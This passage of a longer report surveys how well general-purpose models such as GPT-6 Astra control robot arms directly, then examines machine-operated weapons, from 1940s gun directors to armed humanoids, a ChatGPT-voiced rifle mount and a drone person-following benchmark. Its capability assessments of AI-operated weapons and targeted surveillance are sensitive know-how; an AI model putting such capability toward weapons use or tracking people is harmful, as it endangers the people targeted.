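Berman and colleagues reply that a deployed robot would normally come with a controller. Walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, and a buyer has no reason to remove one and make the chat model set the motor forces. A test of the model alone will therefore underestimate what the model can do once installed in a robot. This is a good reply if the question is what such a robot could do in practice.

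The reply depends on having a good controller, though, and availability varies a lot by skill. Good controllers exist for walking and hovering but not for grasping, as the laundry and the dishes show, and no controller on sale can drive a screw into whatever board a customer puts in front of it. Under SayCan's formula, a robot whose plan is certain to be right but whose skill works only 5% of the time will still fail 95% of the time.

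## Direct control of a robot arm by a general-purpose model

In the summer of 2026, chat models that chose a robot arm's movements themselves nearly always failed. The best completed 5.5% of the LIBERO kitchen tasks. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and people soon posted videos of it controlling real arms. *Understanding Robots* links the interest to Astra's skill at 3D modelling. OpenAI had demonstrated its models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and roboticists wondered whether a model that good at spatial reasoning could also move objects. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap arm and a set of paintbrushes, and after five rounds it had painted a convincing Golden Gate Bridge.

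A video of a robot completing a task doesn't show how often it succeeds. Robocurve, which ran the bottle test in the previous section, counted successes on a pair of real arms. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with eight for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped it and carried it to the slot, but failed over the last few millimetres.

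### One turn of the control loop

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra in more than 2,000 trials. They wrote a program called GPT-GEAR that gives Astra a few simple tools for observing and moving a robot. Astra controls the arm through these tools, without a VLA or other trained policy in between.

Each turn begins with camera images and a set of numbers for the arm's current state. Astra reasons about them and sends a command with three main parts: a shift Δp in metres, a rotation Δq, and a gripper setting between 0 and 1. If the end effector starts at position p with orientation q, its target is

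p_target = p + Δp and q_target = Δq ⊗ q,

where ⊗ means applying one rotation after another. The rotation is a quaternion, a group of four numbers that encodes an axis and an angle.

Suppose the gripper is 12 cm above a block and 3 cm to its left. Astra might command a shift of (0.03, 0, −0.06) metres, which puts the gripper 6 cm above the block, and a 20-degree rotation about the vertical axis to line up the jaws. The quaternion for that rotation is (0.985, 0, 0, 0.174), where 0.985 and 0.174 are the cosine and sine of half the angle. The controller moves the gripper by at most 1 cm and 0.05 radians per step, so this command takes seven steps. By default, a command can last at most ten steps, which limits Astra to about 10 cm per turn.

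A generic controller works out the joint movements. It rejects commands that the joints can't carry out, but it doesn't check whether the arm will hit something. Astra then receives new images and the remaining distance between the gripper and its target, and the next turn begins. Astra keeps a record of its earlier commands and can look up old images. It handles the top two rows in the table of control layers at the start, and ordinary software handles the rest.

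When Astra classifies a simulated task as finished, it queries the simulator to check. If the task isn't finished, Astra can keep trying until it runs out of turns. A robot in a real kitchen wouldn't normally get this second chance.

### Results with a demonstration in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues ran Astra on five existing sets of simulated tasks. One of them, LIBERO-Plus, varies features of the LIBERO tasks, such as the lighting, camera angle and wording of the instruction.

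| Test | Trials | Astra | A strong trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, one arm | 400 | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two arms | 500 | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC, with touch sensors | 160 | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo, a wide mix of harder tasks | 420 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1, a humanoid with jointed fingers | 480 | 19.0% | 60.5% |

In all five tests, Astra's prompt included a demonstration consisting of video frames, a written list of steps and a record of the movements. On UniVTAC, Astra also received touch readings and an exact map of distances. Zhou and colleagues sometimes call the results from these tests zero-shot, which usually means the model has neither trained on the task nor seen an example of it. Astra was not trained for these tasks, but it did see an example, so the scores measure in-context learning.

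Even so, a model that nobody had adapted to these robots did about as well as specialised policies on most of the tests. The exception was the humanoid, where Astra had to position many finger joints at once and often failed to get a stable grip.

On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded more often at tasks that tested memory than at tasks that needed precision or coordinated rotation. It succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts (57%) at memory tasks, such as repeating a sorting order it had watched, and in 33 of 210 attempts (16%) at precision tasks. It succeeded in 11 of 120 attempts (9%) at tasks that required it to coordinate rotation with other movement, such as fastening screws and turning a key in a lock.

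Some failures came from not planning ahead. In one LIBERO-Plus task, Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer correctly, but the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl.

### Exact geometry and real arms

To study such failures, Zhou and colleagues designed LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of 36 scenes in which the goal is easy to understand but the movement is awkward. The robot might have to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, or stand a book upright in a slot. Astra succeeded in four of the 36 scenes (11.1%) without a demonstration and in 18 with one.

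The gains varied by task. Astra went from no successes to four out of four at putting two mugs in a box with their handles facing the right way. It never succeeded at putting a package in a drawer and closing the drawer, with or without help. Because Astra was tested on so few scenes, its true success rate without a demonstration could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

The researchers also ran tests on a real robot with two seven-jointed arms on a wheeled base. The robot attempted each task five times with no demonstration, a true zero-shot test, and five times after Astra had received one demonstration of a similar task.

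| Task on the real robot | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The mango was too long for the gripper, so Astra had to grasp it across its shorter side while avoiding the peach. In the cup task, it sometimes gripped the block well but turned the wrist so far that the joint reached its limit and the arm couldn't finish. It also knocked over the shelf in one attempt. With repeated corrections, a trial could take about 20 minutes.

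Five attempts are too few to show much about any single task. The totals are more informative, though still rough, with plausible ranges of 23% to 59% without a demonstration and 61% to 91% with one. The improvement is probably real, at least for these tasks.

### Written steps and video

In the experiment most relevant to learning from text, Zhou and colleagues gave Astra ten attempts at each of five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, with a different part of the demonstration in the prompt each time. The demonstrations came from the same tasks in altered scenes.

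| Help in the prompt | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 32 (64%) |
| First and last video frames | 23 (46%) |
| A series of video frames | 32 (64%) |
| Written steps | 39 (78%) |
| Recorded movements, first and last frames | 33 (66%) |
| Recorded movements, series of frames | 41 (82%) |
| Recorded movements, written steps | 41 (82%) |
| Recorded movements, series of frames, written steps | 43 (86%) |

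Written steps seemed to help Astra, but video frames alone didn't. Beginners in the laboratory trial reported the opposite, finding YouTube more useful than any chatbot. One task may show why the written steps helped more. Astra had to take a bowl from inside a cabinet drawer, but without help it picked up a different bowl from the top of the cabinet. With the video frames, it went for the right bowl, but the cabinet got in the way of its grasp. With the written steps, it found both the right bowl and a workable approach.

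Recorded movements also helped Astra change its approach when putting a mug in a microwave. It had kept trying to grasp from above, and the microwave door blocked the arm. After receiving a record of the movements, it adapted the recorded path to the new scene, tilted the arm and succeeded.

These samples are small too. Written steps added seven successes, which could easily be chance. The 11-success gap between no help and all three kinds of help is much harder to attribute to chance. Written steps alone and written steps with recorded movements differed by only two successes, which is no evidence that the movements helped. The evidence for recorded movements comes from the comparisons with video, where they added nine or ten successes each time.

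A record of movements is a table of numbers, which counts as text on the strict definition, so adding text alone raised Astra's success rate from 64% to 82% in this experiment. Unlike the writing found in books, this text described a successful run of the same task on a robot, which somebody first had to obtain and then turn into words and numbers. Astra also had camera views of the scene as it worked, so the text supplemented its vision.

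A separate test measured how well Astra judges distance, a weakness of the earlier chat models. With camera images alone, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of 40 attempts at four difficult tasks. Its success rate rose to 60% when it also received numbers describing each camera's lens and position. It was also 60% with a tool that returned the exact coordinates of any point, and 67.5% with a full map of distances. Astra can apparently work out much of the distance information on its own. In three examples, its estimates were wrong by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 cm. Errors of that size are small enough for approaching a bowl, but they are roughly 10 to 20 times the width of the pilot hole for a No. 8 screw.

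### Touch written as numbers

Brooks thinks touch is the sense robots most need, and it seems to be the one text is least able to convey. Zhou and colleagues tested touch on five UniVTAC tasks, with 100 attempts for each arrangement. Sensors on the simulated gripper measured contact, and the researchers gave Astra the readings either as pictures of the sensor surface or as text giving the force in each of three directions.

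| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Camera and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces in text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch images and forces in text | 48% |

The advantage of text over touch images is too large to be due to chance. Astra also used the numbers sensibly. While plugging in an HDMI cable, it treated a rise in vertical force as a sign that something was blocking the plug, changed its position and pushed again once the force had dropped.

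Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, went further by giving Astra written advice on what the readings mean. For each of five UniVTAC tasks, Astra first summarised 40 expert demonstrations in a short guide. One piece of advice was to back off if the contact pressure rises but the object isn't going in, then change the angle or position and try again. Astra also kept some sample touch images for reference. It then attempted each task 100 times and succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on average, compared with 96.2% for the best policy trained on touch data.

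In one task, inserting a tube into a hole, Astra succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts with touch sensing and 31 without it. In one successful attempt, it tried the hole from straight above, then from the left, and retreated both times because the sensor surface was deforming. It detected less resistance from the right and pushed the tube in.

The 93.8% isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 72.5% on UniVTAC, because they used all eight tasks and different settings. The title's claim that Astra outperforms specialised touch models is also overstated, since one of those models had a higher average.

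Both experiments suggest that some somatic knowledge is easier to share than it seems. A fitter can't say in newtons how a blocked plug feels, but a sensor can measure the force, and Astra can reason from the number. The robot still needs that sensor, and most grippers don't have one in the fingertips. Simulators also model contact less accurately than anything else, and neither study tested this approach with real touch sensors.

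### The RoboDojo team's evaluation

Two of the paper's findings are worth checking against other groups' work. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the RoboDojo team, supports the finding that Astra does well overall, but does not support the finding that demonstrations help it.

Astra attempted each of the 42 RoboDojo tasks 50 times, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.3%. However, Astra had an advantage because its prompt described each task and how the simulator would score it, information the trained policies hadn't received.

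Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts to solve an equation with blocks and 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped object into place, while no trained policy reached 1% on either task. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did in 59% of attempts. Across all the precision tasks, Astra's success rate was 4%.

Other general-purpose models did very badly with the same controls. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, although DeepSeek-Flash had only ten attempts per task. So the interface doesn't explain Astra's success, and Astra's results are weak evidence about chat models in general.

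Zhang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations helped Astra in 340 scenes from 34 of the tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.9% of the scenes without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with the same one described in text. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' finding that written steps and recorded movements helped.

The contradiction may come from the tasks or from the examples. RoboDojo is harder, and an example can't help much if Astra already understands the task but can't move precisely enough. Astra may also have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. Zhang and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test either. They also used a lower reasoning setting than Zhou and colleagues did, and their text described one particular movement path, which may be less useful than a list of steps. Their result is statistically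 stronger because it comes from 340 scenes rather than 50 attempts, and it at least shows that not every demonstration helps.

Astra could correct its mistakes during an attempt by using what had happened so far. Zhang and colleagues interfered with the robot in eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down. When the researchers reversed the directions of the robot's axes, it succeeded in four, and in one of those its output stated that it had confused forwards and backwards.

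The team also tried real arms, but stopped because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of in-context learning in VLAs, includes a small pilot with Astra on two real arms. Astra attempted the study's easiest and hardest tasks, five times each with ten demonstrations and five times each without any. It put a square on a peg once under each condition and never finished sorting a set of objects into containers. The demonstrations made almost no difference. The pilot is far too small to settle the disagreement, but the pattern matched what the other groups saw. Astra always identified the right objects and moved purposefully towards the goal, then had trouble with physical details, such as choosing a grasp that suited an object's shape.

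### Working with a VLA

The chat models in the previous section made a VLA worse at familiar tasks when they supervised it, but Astra is a better supervisor. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot maker Galbot, compares Astra controlling the arms alone with Astra working alongside the VLA π0.5. When the two worked together, π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with its own.

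| Test, 50 attempts each | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, two arms | about 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |

The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 comes from published results, while the Galbot team ran the other tests itself. π0.5 had trained on the RoboDojo tasks, and its movements helped there. It supplied 86% of the steps in the joint runs, and Astra supplied the rest. The largest gains came in tasks such as folding clothes and building a tower. π0.5 had not trained on the RoboLab tasks, most of which involved picking up one object and putting it somewhere. Astra could already do this almost perfectly. The three extra failures in the joint runs are too few to show that π0.5 made the results worse, but it clearly helped little.

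The team chose RoboDojo tasks at which π0.5 had mostly done badly, so the benefit of combining the two might be smaller on a representative set. Still, the results show that Astra can seem excellent or poor at controlling an arm depending on the tasks, since it scored 98% on one set and 26% on another with the same basic method.

Jointed fingers again made a big difference. On ten tasks with simulated robot hands, Astra alone averaged a progress score of 16.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 and 61.6 for the two together. Astra sometimes pushed the object away when closing the fingers.

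### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Some researchers now think robot-specific models may become unnecessary. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movement. The robotics industry had spent years asking who would become "the OpenAI of robotics", and Zeeshan Zia, a scientist at Amazon, suggested that the answer might be OpenAI, Huxiu reports.

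The best argument for this view is how quickly general models have improved. With the same controls, GPT-5.5 almost never completed a RoboDojo task, while Astra beat every trained policy on the leaderboard. A general model also has knowledge that a small policy lacks, such as how to solve an equation, and nobody has to collect more robot data for each new version.

Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything". He points out that it is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Outside estimates put models like Astra in the trillions of parameters. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, has 3.3 billion and takes 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement.

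Delays are currently very long, especially for walking. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes for a LIBERO-Plus task, about nine times as long as trained policies took, and 28 minutes for a RoboDojo task. When the Galbot team had Astra plan a simulated humanoid's body movements, 30 seconds of motion required 250 responses averaging 40 seconds each. The simulator was paused for those responses, which took nearly three hours in total. Astra would have to be more than 300 times faster to do this in real time. The robot didn't reach its goal in any of five attempts.

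The same problem also raises the cost. In the Galbot team's RoboDojo tests, Astra used an average of 23 million tokens per attempt when it worked alone, and about 12 million with π0.5. Much of this is probably the same history, which the model rereads on every turn, but it would still be expensive for a task as simple as putting a bottle in a bin.

Precision is a more serious long-term problem than delay or cost, because computing usually gets cheaper and a tabletop arm can work slowly. Astra fails at inserting and aligning things even when it has plenty of time, so speed alone would not fix this. These tasks are also hard for specialised models. Huxiu describes experiments by Physical Intelligence in which a robot could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further reinforcement learning to line it up quickly and accurately with a small M3 screw.

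Specialised models are also becoming more general. In August 2026, the start-ups Generalist and Skild both showed models that could do a task after one human demonstration. Generalist's model removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block inside, without being told to. Pete Florence, the company's chief executive, said this eased his worry that robots' ability to generalise came entirely from their language models and not from physical data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then did the same task by controlling an arm directly, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

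For now, the test results favour using Astra when the hard part of a task is working out what to do, and a trained policy when it is contact or finger movement. This could change quickly. Nobody has had long to study Astra, and a confident forecast that general models will never master precise movement would rest largely on one model's failures.

Replacement may also be less direct. Understanding Robots predicts that engineers will use Astra to build simulations and produce training data for smaller models. One researcher has already used it to turn recordings of a real robot into a working simulation. A small policy trained this way could run on the robot itself, with Astra used only in training.

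### Is this learning from text?

Astra's success doesn't show that a model can learn physical skills from text alone, because Astra also learned from images. None of these experiments tested a text-only model. On a looser reading of "from text", the answer depends on what else Astra learned from.

OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's training data to show whether it included recordings of robots. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and lists computer use, browsing and software engineering among its strengths. If the training data included many robot recordings, Astra would be closer to a very large vision-language-action model than to a chatbot that had learned manual skills from text.

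OpenAI's history suggests why it might have left robot data out and why it might have included it. In 2018, it trained a robot hand to turn objects, and later to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It then closed its robotics team because, according to co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, robotics had no equivalent of the internet's huge supply of text. But chief executive Sam Altman has since said that OpenAI will build humanoid robots, which gives the company a reason to collect robot data.

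Astra has controlled several very different arms, including one that costs about $150, and it sometimes coped when researchers reversed the robot's axes. These results suggest Astra hadn't just memorised recordings from a few robots, though it may still have learned general lessons from many robots.

Training in computer use may be part of the explanation. To operate a computer, a model looks at a screen, chooses where to click, sees what happened and tries again. Controlling an arm through GPT-GEAR follows the same cycle, with a gripper in place of a pointer. If Astra practised on computers by trial and error, it could have learned to correct its movements without using a robot. This is speculation, but it would fit the results, because clicking requires accurate positioning but no control of force.

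## What operating a weapon would require

A robot using a firearm would face many of the same physical problems as one using a screwdriver. It would have to hold the weapon, work its controls, point it and stay steady. A person or a system would also have to decide whether to use it, which is usually a harder decision than with a screwdriver.

Many weapons don't need hands. A warship's gun turret, for example, has built-in motors and a control interface, so it turns when it receives an electronic signal. Whether an AI could operate a weapon therefore depends heavily on how the weapon is controlled, because firing a rifle made for human hands requires dexterity that operating a weapon already connected to a computer doesn't.

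### Five parts of the skill

Handling a firearm combines abilities that come from different kinds of data, and machines are much further ahead in some than in others.

| Part of the skill | What could supply it | How far machines have got |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Text | Language models follow written procedures for many machines |
| Grasping and manipulation | Robot demonstrations and practice, preferably with touch sensing | Robots hold rigid objects well but often fail at fine finger work |
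| Pointing | Measurements of the machine and readings from its sensors | Powered gun mounts have done it automatically since the 1940s |
| Coping with disturbance | Practice in simulation, or an engineer's model of the machine | Good in aircraft and on fixed mounts, less reliable on legs |
| Judgement about whether to act | Laws and past cases, plus facts about the scene that no text contains | No public test shows that a machine can do it reliably |

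Text records procedure better than any other part of operating a weapon. A text-only model could learn the procedure from manuals, though developers train chatbots to refuse some requests about weapons. As with the wood screw, a manual doesn't describe the condition of the particular weapon being used.

Grasping is only partly solved. Many robot hands can hold a rigid object, but a weapon made for people also has small controls that some fingers must work while the others keep their grip. Even GPT-6 Astra did badly with jointed hands, though none of its tasks involved a weapon. Robot makers can avoid the problem by fixing a weapon to the machine's body, as several armies have done with four-legged robots.

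Disturbances are a bigger problem for a robot on legs than for a mount bolted to the ground. Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*, a Romanian news report, says that a humanoid robot relies on about 20 motors, which must all work perfectly, and that such robots often lose their balance. It quotes Prahlad Vadakkepat of the National University of Singapore, who says that a person falling next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asks whether a humanoid could do the same.

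People can also practise shooting in simulation. In the best-known study of this, from 2014, Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman reported that students who had played a shooting game for 20 minutes with a pistol-shaped controller hit a mannequin's head 99% more often than other students did, and the rest of its body 33% more often. The journal retracted the paper in 2017 because of irregularities in the data. Bushman published a new experiment in 2019 that again found more hits to the head, but the game rewarded such hits, so players may have aimed at the head more often without becoming more accurate. Experiments with a video game are also weak evidence about the laser simulators that armies and police forces use, which are much closer to live shooting.

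More training data would help least with judgement. A language model can learn the laws of war from text, but as Ryle held, reciting a rule is different from acting in line with it. The model would also need to know who is in front of the weapon and what they are doing. When the target is rare, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate system can be the wrong ones. Suppose a machine searches a crowd of 1,000 people for one wanted person. It recognises that person 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it flags about ten innocent people, so anyone it flags has about a 9% chance of being the wanted person.

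A human check doesn't necessarily fix this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* quotes a *Washington Post* report on Lavender, software that Israel used to select targets. According to the *Post*, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the software's predictions, and at times they only had to check that the target was male.

### Machines that pointed guns in the 1940s

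Machines aimed weapons long before they could process language. During the Second World War, an aircraft could travel hundreds of metres while a shell was on its way up, so gunners had little hope of judging by eye where to aim. Armies used machines called gun directors, which measured an aircraft's path and calculated where the guns should point. Early directors calculated with gears and shafts, and needed several people to turn handwheels.

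Bell Labs developed the M-9, an electrical gun director, for the US Army. It represented distances and speeds as voltages, and its output went to motors that turned the guns. The SCR-584 radar could follow an aircraft automatically and feed its position to the director. Together they formed a closed loop that used the target's position and no text.

Britain used this equipment against V-1 flying bombs in the summer of 1944. After the guns moved to the coast, they destroyed 17% of the bombs that entered their zone in the first week and 74% in the last week of August. The director was one reason for the improvement, along with new shells that exploded when they came near a target and the crews' growing experience. V-1s also flew straight at a steady speed, so their paths were unusually easy to predict. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on the harder problem of predicting the path of a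 plane whose pilot swerves. His predictor never entered service, but the work helped inspire cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals.

Later systems needed even less human help. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that has protected ships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a separate order for each target. Control engineers wrote its rules. A language model would add nothing to this kind of aiming and would be far too slow to do it. Much of the relevant theory is now in textbooks, so in one sense the skill is in text, but engineers still had to measure each machine.

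### The voice-commanded rifle

In January 2025, a video of a rifle that responded to ChatGPT spread widely online. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* identifies the rifle's maker only by his online name, STS 3D. In the video, STS 3D told ChatGPT aloud that they were under attack from two directions and that it should respond. The motorised mount then swung the rifle round quickly and fired at nearby walls.

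The language model did less than it appears to in the video. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets other software hold spoken conversations with a model, interpreted the man's speech and returned directions that the device could use. The motors and their controller moved the rifle and produced the speed that made the video alarming. The man himself said which directions the supposed attack was coming from, so the video is not evidence that the model could find a target or tell an attacker from a bystander.

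The voice interface made the machine easier to command by turning a loosely worded order into a sequence of movements. SayCan divided the work in the same way, but it also checked whether each action was possible.

OpenAI cut off the developer's access. This removed the language model from the device, but the mount and its motors still worked. OpenAI told the news site *Futurism* that it had identified the violation and contacted the developer before the site asked about the video.

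### A fighter aircraft flown by software trained in simulation

The X-62A is much better evidence that a machine can learn a demanding combat skill. It is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it in place of the pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test agents that had learned air combat through reinforcement learning in simulation.

The programme began in a simulator, with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. An agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real aircraft has to get from sensors and from looking out of the window.

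AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Over 21 test flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to take over during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired a weapon, and DARPA didn't announce who won.

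The flights show that sim-to-real transfer, which had produced the racing drone Swift, can also work for a full-sized fighter. But it needed flight controls that already accepted commands from a computer and a large team to adjust the software between flights. The agents learned to manoeuvre against an aircraft they had been told to fight, so the tests didn't measure whether they could judge whom to fight.

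### Armed robots on legs

Public reports about armed robots often blur the difference between demonstrating a machine, steering it by remote control and letting it act alone. Demonstrations are the most common and the weakest evidence. In 2017, Russian officials released a video of a humanoid called FEDOR firing a pistol with each hand. The clip showed that a robot's hands could hold and fire a handgun, but not how many attempts that had taken or how much a person was involved.

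Phantom MK-1, from the San Francisco company Foundation, is the humanoid with the most military publicity in 2026. Levytska (2026) reports in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that it can operate small arms from pistols to M-16 rifles. Campbell's *March of the Machines*, the *Time* article behind that report, describes the robot brandishing a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 at the company's headquarters. Holding weapons for a visiting reporter does not show that the robot can use them well. Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc says the aim is for Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can".

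Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026, but accounts of the trials don't describe them using weapons. The robots mostly did logistics work in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. They could carry only about 20 kilograms, weren't waterproof and didn't have enough battery life for large-scale use. Mediafax's *Când vor ajunge roboții umanoizi pe front* adds that they mapped buildings and checked areas before soldiers went in.

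Armed tests do not seem to have begun. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, said in July that he expected to begin testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year". The company has research contracts worth about $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, but Channel 24's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* notes that these pay for trials and are not orders for combat robots. In September, TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reported that the Army was supporting a humanoid with protection against gunfire.

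Remote control has a longer record. In 2007, the US Army sent three SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles with machine guns, to Iraq, where soldiers operated them from a distance. Armed four-legged robots also carry the weapon on their bodies, so they don't need hands. China brought one with a rifle on its back to a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, where AFP's reporters saw handlers walk it on a leash but didn't see it shoot. Later that year, the US Army tested a four-legged robot with a rifle turret in Saudi Arabia. The Army described the turret as AI-enabled, which could mean anything from highlighting objects on an operator's screen to choosing targets.

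It is harder to establish how much autonomy armed machines already have. Digi24 reports that drones in Ukraine can identify and target objectives on their own. In *Прототип на Терминатор*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, Pathak says that a person gives the order to destroy a target and that the drones only travel autonomously. Both accounts could be true if they describe different drones or different stages of the same flight, since a drone can follow a target automatically after a person has chosen it.

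Pathak wants Phantom to work in a similar way. He says the robots should eventually recognise targets, wait for a person to send a "yes" or "no", and, if approved, use weapons by themselves. He also says the short message would protect against hackers, because the robot would need little contact with a network. But the person would have very little to judge by. If the robot has described the scene wrongly, the operator may approve a mistake, and if the scene changes after the "yes", the robot has to notice.

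Digi24 states that current Pentagon protocols let automated systems engage only after a person authorises it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean a separate approval for each shot. If it did, Phalanx could not be used in its automatic mode.

### Flying a drone through an office

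A drone takes electronic commands, so whoever controls it needs no dexterity. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a study with Andon Labs, tested whether AI models could use an unarmed drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic chose this simple surveillance task because people could abuse the ability, which also has peaceful uses such as search and rescue.

Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, with five parts: building a map, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. The models write programs for these jobs, so the speed of their answers matters much less than if they controlled each movement directly. In the discussion *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, the benchmark's creators say they also considered direct control, but found that models were very bad at it and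 that it made the drone far too slow to follow anyone. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second covers 3.5 to 7 metres in the time a chat model without extended reasoning typically takes to answer.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It measured success against the performance of its own staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists and who worked with coding agents. Newer models generally got further on every part. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. Its best runs matched or beat the staff on four of the five parts, and its average runs did so on three.

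The difference between best and average matters because each model had ten simulated runs, and a model that reaches the standard in only 7% of runs has about an even chance of doing so at least once in ten. The average is more useful to someone who needs a drone to work on a given day. Anthropic estimates that models' average results trail their best ones by about six months.

Mapping held the models back, with the best result at about 47% of the standard. When Fable 5 attempted the whole task on a real drone, it was noticeably better than the staff's programs at detecting and following the person. However, mistakes in its map led to further mistakes about where the drone was. It once flew the drone into a wall that it had classed as a doorway, and it couldn't fly from one room to another.

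Anthropic calls mapping "the missing piece" and expects the whole task to come within reach once models can map. That seems likely for this office, but the test can't show how well the result would carry over elsewhere. The acknowledged limitations are that the drone flew slowly, the test used a single floor plan with only a few people, and Andon Labs didn't test outdoors or in large crowds. The results also date quickly, since the 15 models tested didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

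The staff's success may matter more than Fable 5's failure. They weren't roboticists, but they had already completed the whole task with help from coding agents. So a model that can't do the job alone can still make it much easier for a person who can supply the missing part.

Two other tests suggest that models have uneven abilities with drones. Holder reports in *DroneBench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, that recent models succeed more than half the time on four control engineering problems, including learning to control an unfamiliar system by experimenting with it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, models chose the drone's actions directly. One small model reached the right area in 90% of simulated episodes but completed only 35%, because models often broke the rules for giving commands or failed to stop at the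 right time. These failures have little to do with flying and resemble that of the Butter-Bench robot that left before anyone had taken the butter.

### Developers' rules on weapons

Developers restrict weapons use in their terms of service, but the restrictions differ and have changed. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses but kept a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons, which it applied a year later to the maker of the rifle mount. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits using Claude to produce, modify or design weapons, or to acquire them illegally. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

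Work for governments can follow separate terms. In 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones and missiles, to build defences against drone attacks. Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms in early 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that Claude would have turned a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinated the drones, but would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. People could have monitored the system and shut it down. The Pentagon instead chose SpaceX/xAI and two defence companies working with OpenAI.

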